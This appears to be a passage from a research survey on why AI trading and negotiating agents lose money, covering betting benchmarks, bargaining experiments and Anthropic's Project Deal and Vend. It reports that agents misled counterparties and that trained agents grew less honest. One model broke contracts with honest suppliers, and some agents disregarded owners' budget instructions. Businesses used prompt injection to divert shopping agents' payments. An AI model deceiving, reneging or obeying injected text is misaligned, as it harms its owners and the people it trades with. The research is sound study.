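The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 come from their best-performing prompts. GPT-5.5 made money although it was less accurate than the market. The test assumes that the agent's orders never move the price, so real returns would be lower.

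Under Kelly betting, 17 of the 18 combinations lost everything, while GPT-5.6 Sol made more than 1,200%. This comparison probably exaggerates the danger, because the formula that Gu and colleagues give for the test can require borrowing, whereas a correct Kelly stake never exceeds the agent's wealth. If an agent puts the chance of an event at p = 0.60 and the price is q = 0.90, it should stake a third of its wealth against the event, but their formula, |p − q|/(1 − q), gives three times its wealth.

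### Why trading agents lose money

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, GPT-5 forecast about as accurately as the market and had a calibration error of only 0.042. It also had the best return of the 23 models tested, but got back just 94 cents for every dollar staked.

Grady and colleagues tested whether agents could make money by betting on football. Each agent started with the equivalent of £100,000 and bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season, using three decades of match data to build forecasting models. Each language model went through the season five times.

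| | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

The main cause was poor forecasting. On the bets they placed, all five were less accurate on average than the bookmakers' odds. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agents systematically misjudged draws and outsiders. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% also made the task harder. The rules required at least one bet on every match day, though a penny was enough.

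Bad bet sizing made the losses worse. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly criterion, but many sized their bets another way. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function to calculate a quarter of the Kelly stake but never managed to use it, and it accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a single match. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that its apparent advantage on a Burnley match was implausible but followed its forecasting model anyway. GPT-5.4 did better in one run by concluding that it couldn't beat the market and cutting its stakes to pennies.

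*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) isolates the effect of bet size by replaying 58 bets from one agent's record on Polymarket. With the same forecasts and the same $580 total, flat stakes of $10 lost 10.7%, while stakes proportional to the advantage the agent saw in each bet lost 55.5%. The agent was most wrong on the bets where it saw the largest advantage. When the researchers added rules that rejected doubtful trades and used a quarter of the Kelly stake, the agent made 15.9%. With so few bets, a handful of outcomes could account for much of that gain.

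This agent forecast badly as well as betting badly. Its Brier score was 0.329, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 0.50. Proper betting probably wouldn't have helped, because it also takes its largest positions where the forecaster and the market disagree most. In Gu and colleagues' simulations, forecasters that were clearly less accurate than the market lost money under every version of proper betting.

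Wang and colleagues summarise a 2025 experiment by Jang and colleagues in which training an agent to predict outcomes correctly made it more accurate but reduced its trading returns. The most accurate version lost 14.8%. An agent that is usually right can still lose money if its wins are small and its losses large.

Some agents trade too much. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 nano, a small older model, with a program that traded at random on the same four replayed Kalshi events. The model lost $110.62 and the random trader lost $5.13. But the model traded 2,077 contracts and the random trader 83, so the model lost slightly less per contract, about 5 cents compared with 6. The fee for an immediate trade was 7% × price × (1 − price), which is at most 1.75 cents per contract. Fees therefore made up no more than about a third of the model's loss, and most of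 the rest came from holding contracts that paid nothing.

In stock trading, luck and the general movement of the market can hide any skill an agent has. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six models 91 times through three periods of US market history, including the 2020 crash. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. After adjusting for exposure to the market and to styles such as growth stocks, Wang found no significant stock-picking skill in any run. In the median run, these exposures accounted for 78% of the return. A single result of −5% is therefore weak evidence that an agent trades badly, and even weaker evidence that someone has exploited it.

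### Did a counterparty take the money?

In most of these tests, no counterparty could have adapted to the agent, because the football bets used bookmakers' past odds and the stock and Kalshi replays used recorded prices. The bookmakers profited on paper, but a perfectly calibrated bettor would have faced the same margin, so the part of the loss due to that margin isn't exploitation.

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each of six frontier models $10,000 to trade against real opponents for 57 days in early 2026. On Kalshi, where the models chose among 29 preselected series of markets, they lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange, they lost an average of only 1.1%, but they traded there for just the last month. Some of the Kalshi losses may reflect adverse selection by better-informed traders, though we can't distinguish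 this from fees and poor forecasts using the returns alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to how accurate their initial predictions were and how well they profited from the correct ones.

The largest live record comes from cryptocurrency. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) follows two groups of agents trading their users' money. In one group, 3,505 agents built on the same Qwen model traded 12 highly speculative coins for 21 days. Neither group showed any ability to predict price movements, and one lost money. Agents without that ability can lose money through costs and bad luck, even if nobody is targeting them.

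Gu and colleagues, one of whom works at Kalshi's research arm, had a better result in a live test. Their agent, based on Gemini 3, used proper betting to turn $200 into $360.67 in 26 days, after $26.31 in fees. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80% to 24%. The researchers present the test as a check that the method can stay profitable after real trading costs, since one short run can't establish that the agent has lasting skill.

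In one live trade, the agent profited from a predictable error by other traders. The market was on whether the official figure for the US oil reserve would be above 415 million barrels. The government had announced a large release of oil, and the price of "yes" had fallen to 12 cents. The agent worked out that the next weekly figure would cover a period ending before any oil left the reserve. It bought 81 "yes" contracts at 12 cents and sold them the next day at 87 cents, making $60.75.

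## Which misjudgements cost AI agents money in bargaining?

Even with an exact valuation of an item, a bargaining agent can misjudge the other side, because it has to estimate the counterparty's reservation price, whether the counterparty is telling the truth, and how likely the counterparty is to walk away. In experiments, AI agents often estimate such things fairly well but still lose money because they don't act on their estimates.

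### What a bargainer has to estimate

Suppose an agent would pay up to $350 for a laptop and can make one offer. Sellers' reservation prices are spread evenly between $150 and $350, and a seller accepts any offer that meets its own. If the agent offers p dollars, its average gain is

(350 − p) × (p − 150)/200,

which is its profit from a deal multiplied by the chance of getting one. The best offer is $250. Half of the sellers accept it, so the agent gains $50 on average.

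An agent that wrongly thinks the prices start at $250 will offer $300. It reaches a deal in 75% of negotiations and makes $50 on each deal, so it averages $37.50 per negotiation. An agent that wrongly thinks they start at $50 will offer $200. It makes $150 on each deal but reaches one in only 25% of negotiations, so it also averages $37.50.

Suppose a seller says it can't take less than $300. If the claim is true, the agent should offer $300 and gain $50. If it is false and the seller would take $200, the agent could offer $200 and gain $150. The agent should offer $200 if more than a third of such claims are false, and $300 otherwise.

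Finally, suppose a seller with a reservation price of $200 asks an agent for $300. The seller might accept a counteroffer of $250, or it might lose patience and leave. The agent gains $50 if it accepts the asking price and $100 if its counteroffer succeeds, so the counteroffer is worth making if the chance of a walkout is below 50%.

| The agent's mistake | Agent's average loss | Change in seller's average gain |
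|---|---|---|
| Thinks reservation prices start at $250 | $12.50 | +$31.25 |
| Thinks reservation prices start at $50 | $12.50 | −$18.75 |
| Believes every claim when half are false | $25 | +$50 |
| Believes no claim when a fifth are false | $20 | −$20 |
| Accepts $300 when the chance of a walkout is 20% | $30 | +$60 |
| Counters when the chance of a walkout is 60% | $10 | −$80 |

All six mistakes cost the agent money, but the seller profits only from the timid ones, because the bold ones make deals fail, which hurts both sides. A counterparty therefore has a reason to encourage timid mistakes, for example by bluffing about its costs or threatening to leave.

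### Why did the better-informed side do worse?

Economic theory predicts that if only one side knows the other's reservation price, that side can usually take most of the gains. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found the opposite with five language models.

In each trial, one model played both buyer and seller of an everyday item such as rice or soap. For up to six rounds, each side sent a message and a price at the same time. Once the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint. The buyer's reservation price was always above the seller's, so a deal was always possible. The researchers ran 80 trials per model in each of four conditions: both sides knew both reservation prices, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each knew only its own. An agent that didn't know the other side's reservation price knew the range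 it came from.

The table shows shares of the surplus, the gap between the two reservation prices. Failed deals count as zero.

| | Buyer's share, both informed | Buyer's share, only seller informed | Seller's share, only buyer informed | Buyer's share, neither informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 68% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 64% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 62% | 49% |
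| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 67% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 64% | 40% |

The uninformed side took more than half with every model, even though the informed side tried to mislead it. GPT-5.2, as judge, rated the informed agents' honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. It rated the uninformed agents' credulity between 2.2 and 2.7, slightly above the neutral score of 2. A second judge, GLM 5.2, also found the informed agents dishonest but rated the uninformed buyers just below neutral for three models, so the finding of mild credulity is less certain than the finding of dishonesty. The researchers did not ask the agents what they believed.

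The prices agents offered explain the result better than their messages do. Uninformed agents opened aggressively, typically about a fifth of the way into the range of the other side's possible reservation prices, measured from the end that favoured them. For rice, where the seller's reservation price lay between $1.20 and $2.10, the buyer's first bid would be about $1.38. About two-thirds of these openings were beyond what the other side could accept, compared with 5–7% when both sides were informed. Informed agents facing uninformed ones made final offers that were worse for themselves than when both sides were informed, by 13% of the surplus for sellers and 21% for buyers. When the researchers removed the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations, the uninformed side still came out ahead, though the buyer's advantage fell by about half.

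This result counts against the view that an agent with worse information will be exploited. But the uninformed agents did well because their opponents wasted an advantage, and another opponent might use it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model, to maximise its own profit. It lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus as an informed buyer and raised it by 35% or 47% as an informed seller, depending on the training method. Against the more aggressive of these sellers, the untrained buyer went from gaining 63% of the surplus to losing 3%, because the average price was above its reservation price.

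The trained agents also became less honest, although their training did not reward deception. The honesty scores the judge gave fell by about 0.35 points for buyers and by up to 0.72 points for sellers. The most aggressive seller closed 28 percentage points fewer deals.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) found a similar failure to use information and also examined what the agents believed. Agents based on Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. Some received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. Another model extracted each agent's beliefs from its written reasoning. By the middle of the negotiation, buyers who had the summary held beliefs about the seller's priorities that were over 70% accurate.

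Knowing the buyer's priorities made the seller worse off. On a scale where 0 is as bad as walking away and 1 is the ideal contract, the seller's average result fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. Sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. The price differed by less than $1,000 depending on whether the seller or the buyer gave up its preferred car model or interior. Requiring agents to name something they wanted in exchange for each concession did not make the final contracts more efficient.

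### How much do wrong beliefs matter?

An agent that does badly may have misread the evidence, lacked information or made poor use of what it knew. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes. Each of 13 models negotiated prices with a programmed counterparty 1,800 times. In every round, the model stated its estimates of the counterparty's reservation price, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive).

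The researchers then reran negotiations and gave the agent help. In one version, it received the correct probabilities given everything the counterparty had done so far. In another, it learned the counterparty's actual reservation price, urgency and stance. The researchers compared the results to divide the gap between the agent and a near-perfect strategy into three parts, and the table shows each part's share. A negative figure for misreading evidence means that the agent did worse with the correct probabilities, and a negative figure for poor decisions means that the fully informed agent beat the near-perfect strategy.

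| | Misreading the evidence | Missing information | Poor decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

Correcting the agents' probabilities helped little. Their own estimates may have been nearly good enough, or the agents may be unable to use probabilities when bargaining. The second explanation seems more likely, because the frontier models' stated estimates did not improve over ten rounds and sometimes got worse. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate estimates of the 13 models but took only 60% of the surplus, compared with 69% for Claude Opus 4.6.

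Better calibration alone would therefore probably not have earned these agents much more money. The stronger agents did very well once they knew the truth, so their weakness was choosing an offer when they were unsure.

### Anchoring, conceding and yielding to pressure

An agent is anchored if the first number it hears pulls its later judgements too far towards that number. A counterparty could exploit this by opening with an extreme price. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) tested for anchoring by repeating the earlier NegotiationArena experiments with newer models. It measured only offers and outcomes, not the models' judgements. In 100 games in which a model bargained with a copy of itself, the rank correlation between the seller's opening price and the final price was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

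These correlations probably exaggerate the effect. The researchers measured both prices by their position between the seller's and buyer's reservation prices, which changed from game to game. If every seller opened at 55 and every deal closed at 50, the two measures would still rise and fall together, even though the opening price had no influence. Setting opening prices at random would be a better test. Cosentino and colleagues also found that the final price of a car followed the first price proposed much more closely than it followed how much either side cared about price, but they did not assign opening prices at random either.

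Ríos and colleagues' results show that opening offers are predictable. Sellers with costs anywhere from 20 to 40 often opened at 50 or another multiple of five. A buyer can learn little about the seller's costs from such an offer, but it can plan its reply in advance.

Other evidence suggests that agents concede too much. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), which recorded offers and outcomes, people settled at about $230,000, halfway between the two sides' limits. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini tended to settle at $225,000, the least the seller could accept, even when they were selling. Some sellers revealed this minimum early, against instructions. Both models are small and old. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* compares agents' results with game-theoretic equilibria and also reports that agents concede too much and give way to anchors and pressure.

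Messages alone can make an agent concede. In Zhang and colleagues' negotiations, all 13 models took less of the surplus, by between 0.9 and 6.3 percentage points, when the counterparty's tone reflected its stance, even though this information should have helped them. The researchers conclude that friendly messages led agents to give away too much, while pressure made them bargain erratically. Most models did worst against a counterparty programmed to bargain hard and apply pressure. Tone had less effect on all 11 models tested when they could see typical prices for real Amazon products, perhaps because those prices were a better guide than tone.

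Most agents respect their own limits. When no mutually acceptable price existed, 12 of the 13 models never agreed to a deal, and the other agreed in about one case in 600. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) measured outcomes in 9,840 supply-chain negotiations. One side accepted a loss in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, but in at most 0.6% of those between stronger ones.

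### Misjudging risk and honesty

Even a strong agent may accept a bad deal if it can't easily tell what the deal is worth. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated catering contracts in which the supplier faced changing ingredient prices, spoilage and lost deliveries. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts were expected to leave a party worse off than no deal. In one of the two most unpredictable settings, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average.

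In a separate test, the models carried out contracts they had not negotiated. The test measured their actions, not their beliefs about the other side's honesty. When the other side broke the contract, the models retaliated in 89.5% to 100% of games. As a supplier, Claude Opus 5 was slow to retaliate and lost an average of 19.6 (in the simulation's money) to customers who never paid, compared with a profit of 53.9 from reliable ones. GPT-5.6 Sol retaliated early enough to lose nothing.

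The agents themselves were often unreliable. As a customer instructed to maximise its own payoff, GPT-5.6 Sol broke its contract with an honest supplier in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment once everything had arrived. An agent that assumes its counterparty will honour the contract could therefore badly misjudge a deal, even if it judges the price correctly.

An agent may also recognise that a counterparty is dishonest but fail to act on that knowledge. In Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues' *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), five agents negotiated 20 projects in a row, and one of them secretly wanted the talks to fail. A deal needed four votes, so the other four could always pass one without the saboteur. After each project, the agents scored one another's trustworthiness. By the fifth project, they ranked the saboteur least trustworthy in at least 82.5% of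 assessments in the main experiment.

Seeing these trust scores alone did not significantly increase the number of agreements. In one setting, Grok 4.1 Fast agents reached a deal 45.5% of the time without scores and 68.5% with scores and instructions on how to use them. The instructions made no significant difference when the scores were random or all equal, so the agents needed both accurate beliefs and a way to use them. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents formed more accurate scores than the Grok agents but benefited less.

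### Can overconfidence help a bargainer?

A bargainer that won't compromise may get a better price than a flexible one. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $350 for a laptop and the seller would take as little as $200. Two flexible bargainers would split the $150 surplus equally. But if the buyer refuses to pay more than $230 because it is sure the seller will give in, a flexible seller's best choice is to accept a $30 gain. The buyer then gains $120 instead of $75. A calibrated buyer would recognise that the seller might hold out, and would pay more if it did.

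If the seller is as stubborn as the buyer, there is no deal. Suppose a fraction f of sellers insist on $120 of the surplus, and the rest are flexible. An overconfident buyer gains $120 × (1 − f) on average. A flexible buyer gains $75 from a flexible seller and $30 from a stubborn one. The overconfident buyer therefore gains more on average as long as fewer than 60% of sellers are stubborn.

The seller also has to know that the buyer won't move. A seller that can test a copy of the buyer's model could find this out, so being predictable helps the buyer here. But if the seller's reservation price is really $250, the overconfident buyer loses a deal that could have earned it up to $100.

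Albert Kyle and F. Albert Wang described a similar effect in financial trading in 1997. In their model, two traders have private information about the same asset, and each one's orders move the price. An overconfident trader places larger orders, so a rational rival who knows this places smaller ones to avoid moving the price further. The overconfident trader can then earn more than the rival, and more than it would earn if it were rational. But if both are overconfident, they trade too much and earn less than two rational traders would.

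The economist Muhamet Yildiz showed that optimism can delay a deal when both sides expect new evidence soon. Suppose two sides are dividing a $150 surplus, and tomorrow's news will determine which has the stronger position. The stronger side will get $120 and the other $30. Each side thinks it has an 80% chance of being the stronger one, so it expects $102. Waiting costs 10% of the surplus, which lowers that to about $92. No split of $150 gives both sides that much today, so they wait and lose $15 between them. If they agreed that the chance was 50%, each would expect only $67.50 from waiting, and they would settle at once.

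Yildiz also proved that two sides agree immediately if both will remain optimistic about their bargaining power for long enough. Neither can hope to change the other's mind soon, so they have little reason to wait.

None of the experiments with AI agents varied overconfidence alone, so the evidence that overconfidence would help an agent is indirect. The uninformed agents in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study gained by opening aggressively, but they opened that way because they were unsure of the other side's price, and nobody measured whether they were overconfident.

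An agent can also bargain hard without being overconfident. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 216 people, two language models from 2024, and simple Bayesian programs in a game of trading coloured chips. The programs kept explicit probabilities for what the chips were worth to the other players, updated them after every response, and made the offer with the highest expected gain. Players often rejected these offers, but the programs still earned more than the people or the language models. The language models made generous offers, sometimes giving up five chips for one, and other players usually accepted them. The researchers did not measure the language models' beliefs. A 2026 version of the paper reports the same contrast with several frontier models.

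An owner can also make an agent firmer through its instructions. Liang and Xu told their agents how much each side would lose by waiting. The experiment's design explained part of the variation in how agents split the surplus, and these figures accounted for 90% of that part. An owner could tell an agent to bargain as if delay cost it less than it really does, without changing its estimates of the other side. The best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. Too much patience is expensive, however. The agents took about three rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in theory, and at the assumed costs of waiting, the delay used up between 21% and 34% of the possible gains.

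## What happens when agents of unequal ability trade for people?

People whose agents run on weaker models usually pay more as buyers and receive less as sellers. The loss on a single deal is often small, and they may not notice it. Nobody has shown how much of the loss comes from miscalibration, because a stronger model also tends to be better at arithmetic, persuasion and following instructions.

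### A market for employees' belongings

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging app, without consulting the employees.

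The researchers ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. The employees later exchanged their goods as agreed in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. They didn't know which market was real or how the four differed until they had completed a survey.

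The same items were for sale in all four markets, so the researchers could compare their prices. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for an item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was more than a fifth of the median price, $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them.

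The random assignment makes this good evidence that the model mattered. But the agents chose which deals to pursue, and Anthropic warns that the estimated price effects may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. The raw averages are even less reliable. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 from the item-by-item comparison, probably because the two groups bought different things.

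People with the weaker agent seemed not to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated their deals 4.05 on average when Opus had represented them and 4.06 when Haiku had. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so a modest preference could easily have gone undetected.

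The participants in this pilot were volunteers trading with colleagues and spending the company's money, and one told Claude that it was important to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler". No one had a business reason to seek out and exploit the Haiku agents, as a professional counterparty might have.

### Pairing strong agents with weak ones

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) paired agents of unequal ability. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent haggled over real cars, electronic devices and homes. Both knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The strong agent was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. The weak ones were GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models, all now very old. The table covers 39 purchases that every pairing completed, and compares each weak agent's results with those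 of DeepSeek-R1 trading against a copy of itself.

| Weak agent | As buyer, paid | As seller, received |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2% more | 14% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% more | 8% less |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1% more | 7% less |

These are percentages of the price, and a seller's profit falls by a much larger percentage. A dealer who buys a car for $20,000 and sells it for $25,000 makes $5,000. If a weak agent sells the car for 14% less, the dealer loses $3,500, or 70% of the profit. Homes also dominate these averages. The average payment was over $1.2 million in every pairing, so the figures are a poor guide to what people would lose when buying or selling a phone.

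Agents sometimes accepted deals that their instructions ruled out. Buyers' budgets ranged from 80% of the wholesale cost to 120% of the retail price. At the lowest budget, no price suited both sides, so the agents should have walked away. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget as a buyer in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 1.7% and 0.5%. All nine models tested made both kinds of error.

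Large budgets caused a different problem. Some buyers' agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, and the seller then quoted a price close to it, above the retail price. The buyers accepted even though their instructions included the retail price, so the mistake came from weak strategy or gullibility rather than missing information. Even when they didn't overpay, agents bargained less hard when they had more to spend. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the budget where they did worst than at the one where they did best.

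In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, which used newer models, the weakest group accepted loss-making contracts far more often than the rest. Two models in that group that don't reason step by step before answering accepted nearly all of these contracts. GPT-4o-mini accepted them in 36.2% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is in the same group but does reason, did so in only 2.9%. The three most capable models never did when they negotiated with copies of themselves.

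In 109 of the 138 classified cases, a buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. This mistake resembles overconfidence. Suppose a buyer orders 80 units to resell at $60 each, and demand averages 80 units with a standard deviation of 10. If the buyer assumes it will sell them all, it expects $4,800 in revenue. But it has units left over when demand is low and no extra units to sell when demand is high, so on average it sells about 76 units and takes in about $4,560. If it pays $4,700 for the order, it expects to make $100 but loses about $140 on average. However, the agents' instructions included the correct demand figures, so the agents either miscalculated or ignored the instruction to reject losing contracts.

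Among models from one company, the stronger one took more of the gains. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which made $680 when it was the seller. But this pattern didn't hold between companies. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept 27% of the surplus when it sold to the flagship models of OpenAI and Google. It could find efficient contracts, and captured 98.7% of the possible gains when it negotiated with itself, but it conceded too much as a seller. An owner who chooses an agent by its general ability may therefore get a poor bargainer.

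### Shopping among many sellers

A shopping agent also has to decide which sellers to contact and when to stop looking. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, asked about prices and amenities, received proposals and paid for one. An order had value to the customer only if it met every requirement. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result.

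Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. In many conditions, the models almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose contractors. GPT-4.1 accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold advantage.

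An agent loses nothing by taking the first proposal if all the proposals are equally good. But if prices are spread evenly between $8 and $12, the first proposal costs $10 on average and the cheapest of three costs $9, so an agent that never waits loses an average of $1 per order. A business that knows an agent will accept the first proposal can reply instantly and charge $12. Agents might take the first proposal because they underestimate how much better later ones will be, or because they don't compare proposals at all. The experiment didn't record what the agents expected, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

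When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses, and some chose worse ones.

The researchers also let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some of it cited invented awards or reviews, some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and some used prompt injection, which disguises text as a system instruction telling the agent whom to choose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the strongest prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small downloadable models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the manipulative business. Yet Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the two models that, in some conditions,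 accepted the first proposal every time, so an agent that resists manipulation can evidently still be exploited by a seller who responds quickly.

Later work suggests that order still matters. *PriceBench* (2026), a September test of booking agents, measures a model's preferences about price, quality and brand only if the model first passes a check for order bias, on the grounds that those preferences can't be identified otherwise. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), published in October, found a strong bias towards options that appear early. It also expresses the effect of a marketing cue as a price. If an agent is as likely to choose an item at $52 with a "bestseller" badge as at $50 without one, the badge is worth $2 to the seller. Agents responded to only some cues, and models partly shared this pattern, so a seller could use some of what it learned from one model on another.

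### A shopkeeper that gave things away

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Customers talked it into discounts and got some items free, including a tungsten cube. It quoted prices for other metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. It also passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of the soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online. An employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic staff, since nearly all the customers were staff. The agent then announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

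Quoting a price without checking the cost is arguably overconfident, but an agent can give away a tungsten cube without misestimating anything. Anthropic suggested that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to such requests.

In the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic switched the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager, and discounts fell by about 80%. But the manager ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. It tripled the number of refunds, doubled that of store credits, and approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused.

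Customers could still find weaknesses to exploit. One employee asked the shop to fix a price for onions to be delivered in January. The manager was ready to guarantee 65 cents a pound on 400 pounds and pay the difference if the market price rose. The contract wasn't obviously bad, because the customer would have paid the shop if the price fell. But someone who asks for such a deal may know more about onion prices than the shop does. The agents dropped the plan only when another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and its entire inventory when Anthropic let them test the shop.

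### What causes the gaps?

Prices alone rarely show why an agent did badly. In Project Deal, an Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby for $60, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent listed the same ruby for $40, and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35. Haiku may have underestimated what people would pay, or it may have estimated this correctly but been too keen to sell.

Sometimes the main problem is that agents know too little about their owners. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel to Project Deal, employees in six offices sent agents to swap books for them. After a five-minute chat, an agent could tell which of two books its owner would prefer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because of this lack of knowledge, and that the agents traded well given what they knew. Better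 calibration wouldn't have helped much, because an agent that correctly says it is 61% sure still picks the wrong book 39% of the time. Similarly, in Project Deal, an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

Strategy also matters, though the evidence on how much is mixed. In Project Deal, sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from their higher asking prices. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Project Swap found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), which ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents using prompts from competition entrants, found that principles from human negotiation theory remained crucial. The entrants had designed and refined their prompts, whereas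 Project Deal's participants had only mentioned a preferred style in a short interview. Careful instructions might therefore close part of the gap between a weak model and a strong one.

None of these studies changed an agent's calibration alone. Zhang and colleagues came closest in the bargaining tests described earlier, when they gave agents the correct probabilities about their counterparties. But this improved the agents' information as well as their calibration.

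A cleaner experiment could use secondhand laptops like those in the earlier example, worth $500 if they work and nothing otherwise. A model would read a description of each laptop and estimate the chance that it works. The researchers would use results from a separate batch to correct the model's probabilities without changing their order, so 0.90 might become 0.70, but the correction would add no information about which laptops are better. A fixed rule would convert each probability into a reservation price, and the same bargaining agent would receive, at random, the price based on either the original probability or the corrected one.

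The experiment should also include a seller that has studied the agent. Suppose 70% of the laptops that the model rates at 0.90 work, so they are worth $350 on average. The table shows the agent's average result per laptop.

| | Seller always asks $400 | Seller asks $1 below the agent's reservation price |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability, 0.90 | Buys, loses $50 | Buys for $449, loses $99 |
| Corrected probability, 0.70 | Declines, $0 | Buys for $349, gains $1 |

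The difference between the rows is the effect of calibration. In the top row, the difference between the columns is the extra amount the seller gains by adapting to the agent's error. Repeating the experiment with a weak and a strong bargaining model would show whether skill can make up for bad forecasts, or whether a strong bargainer with a bad forecast closes more losing deals. The researchers would also have to check that each model respects the reservation price it receives, since several of the models Zhu and colleagues tested often did not.

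### Losses that owners don't notice

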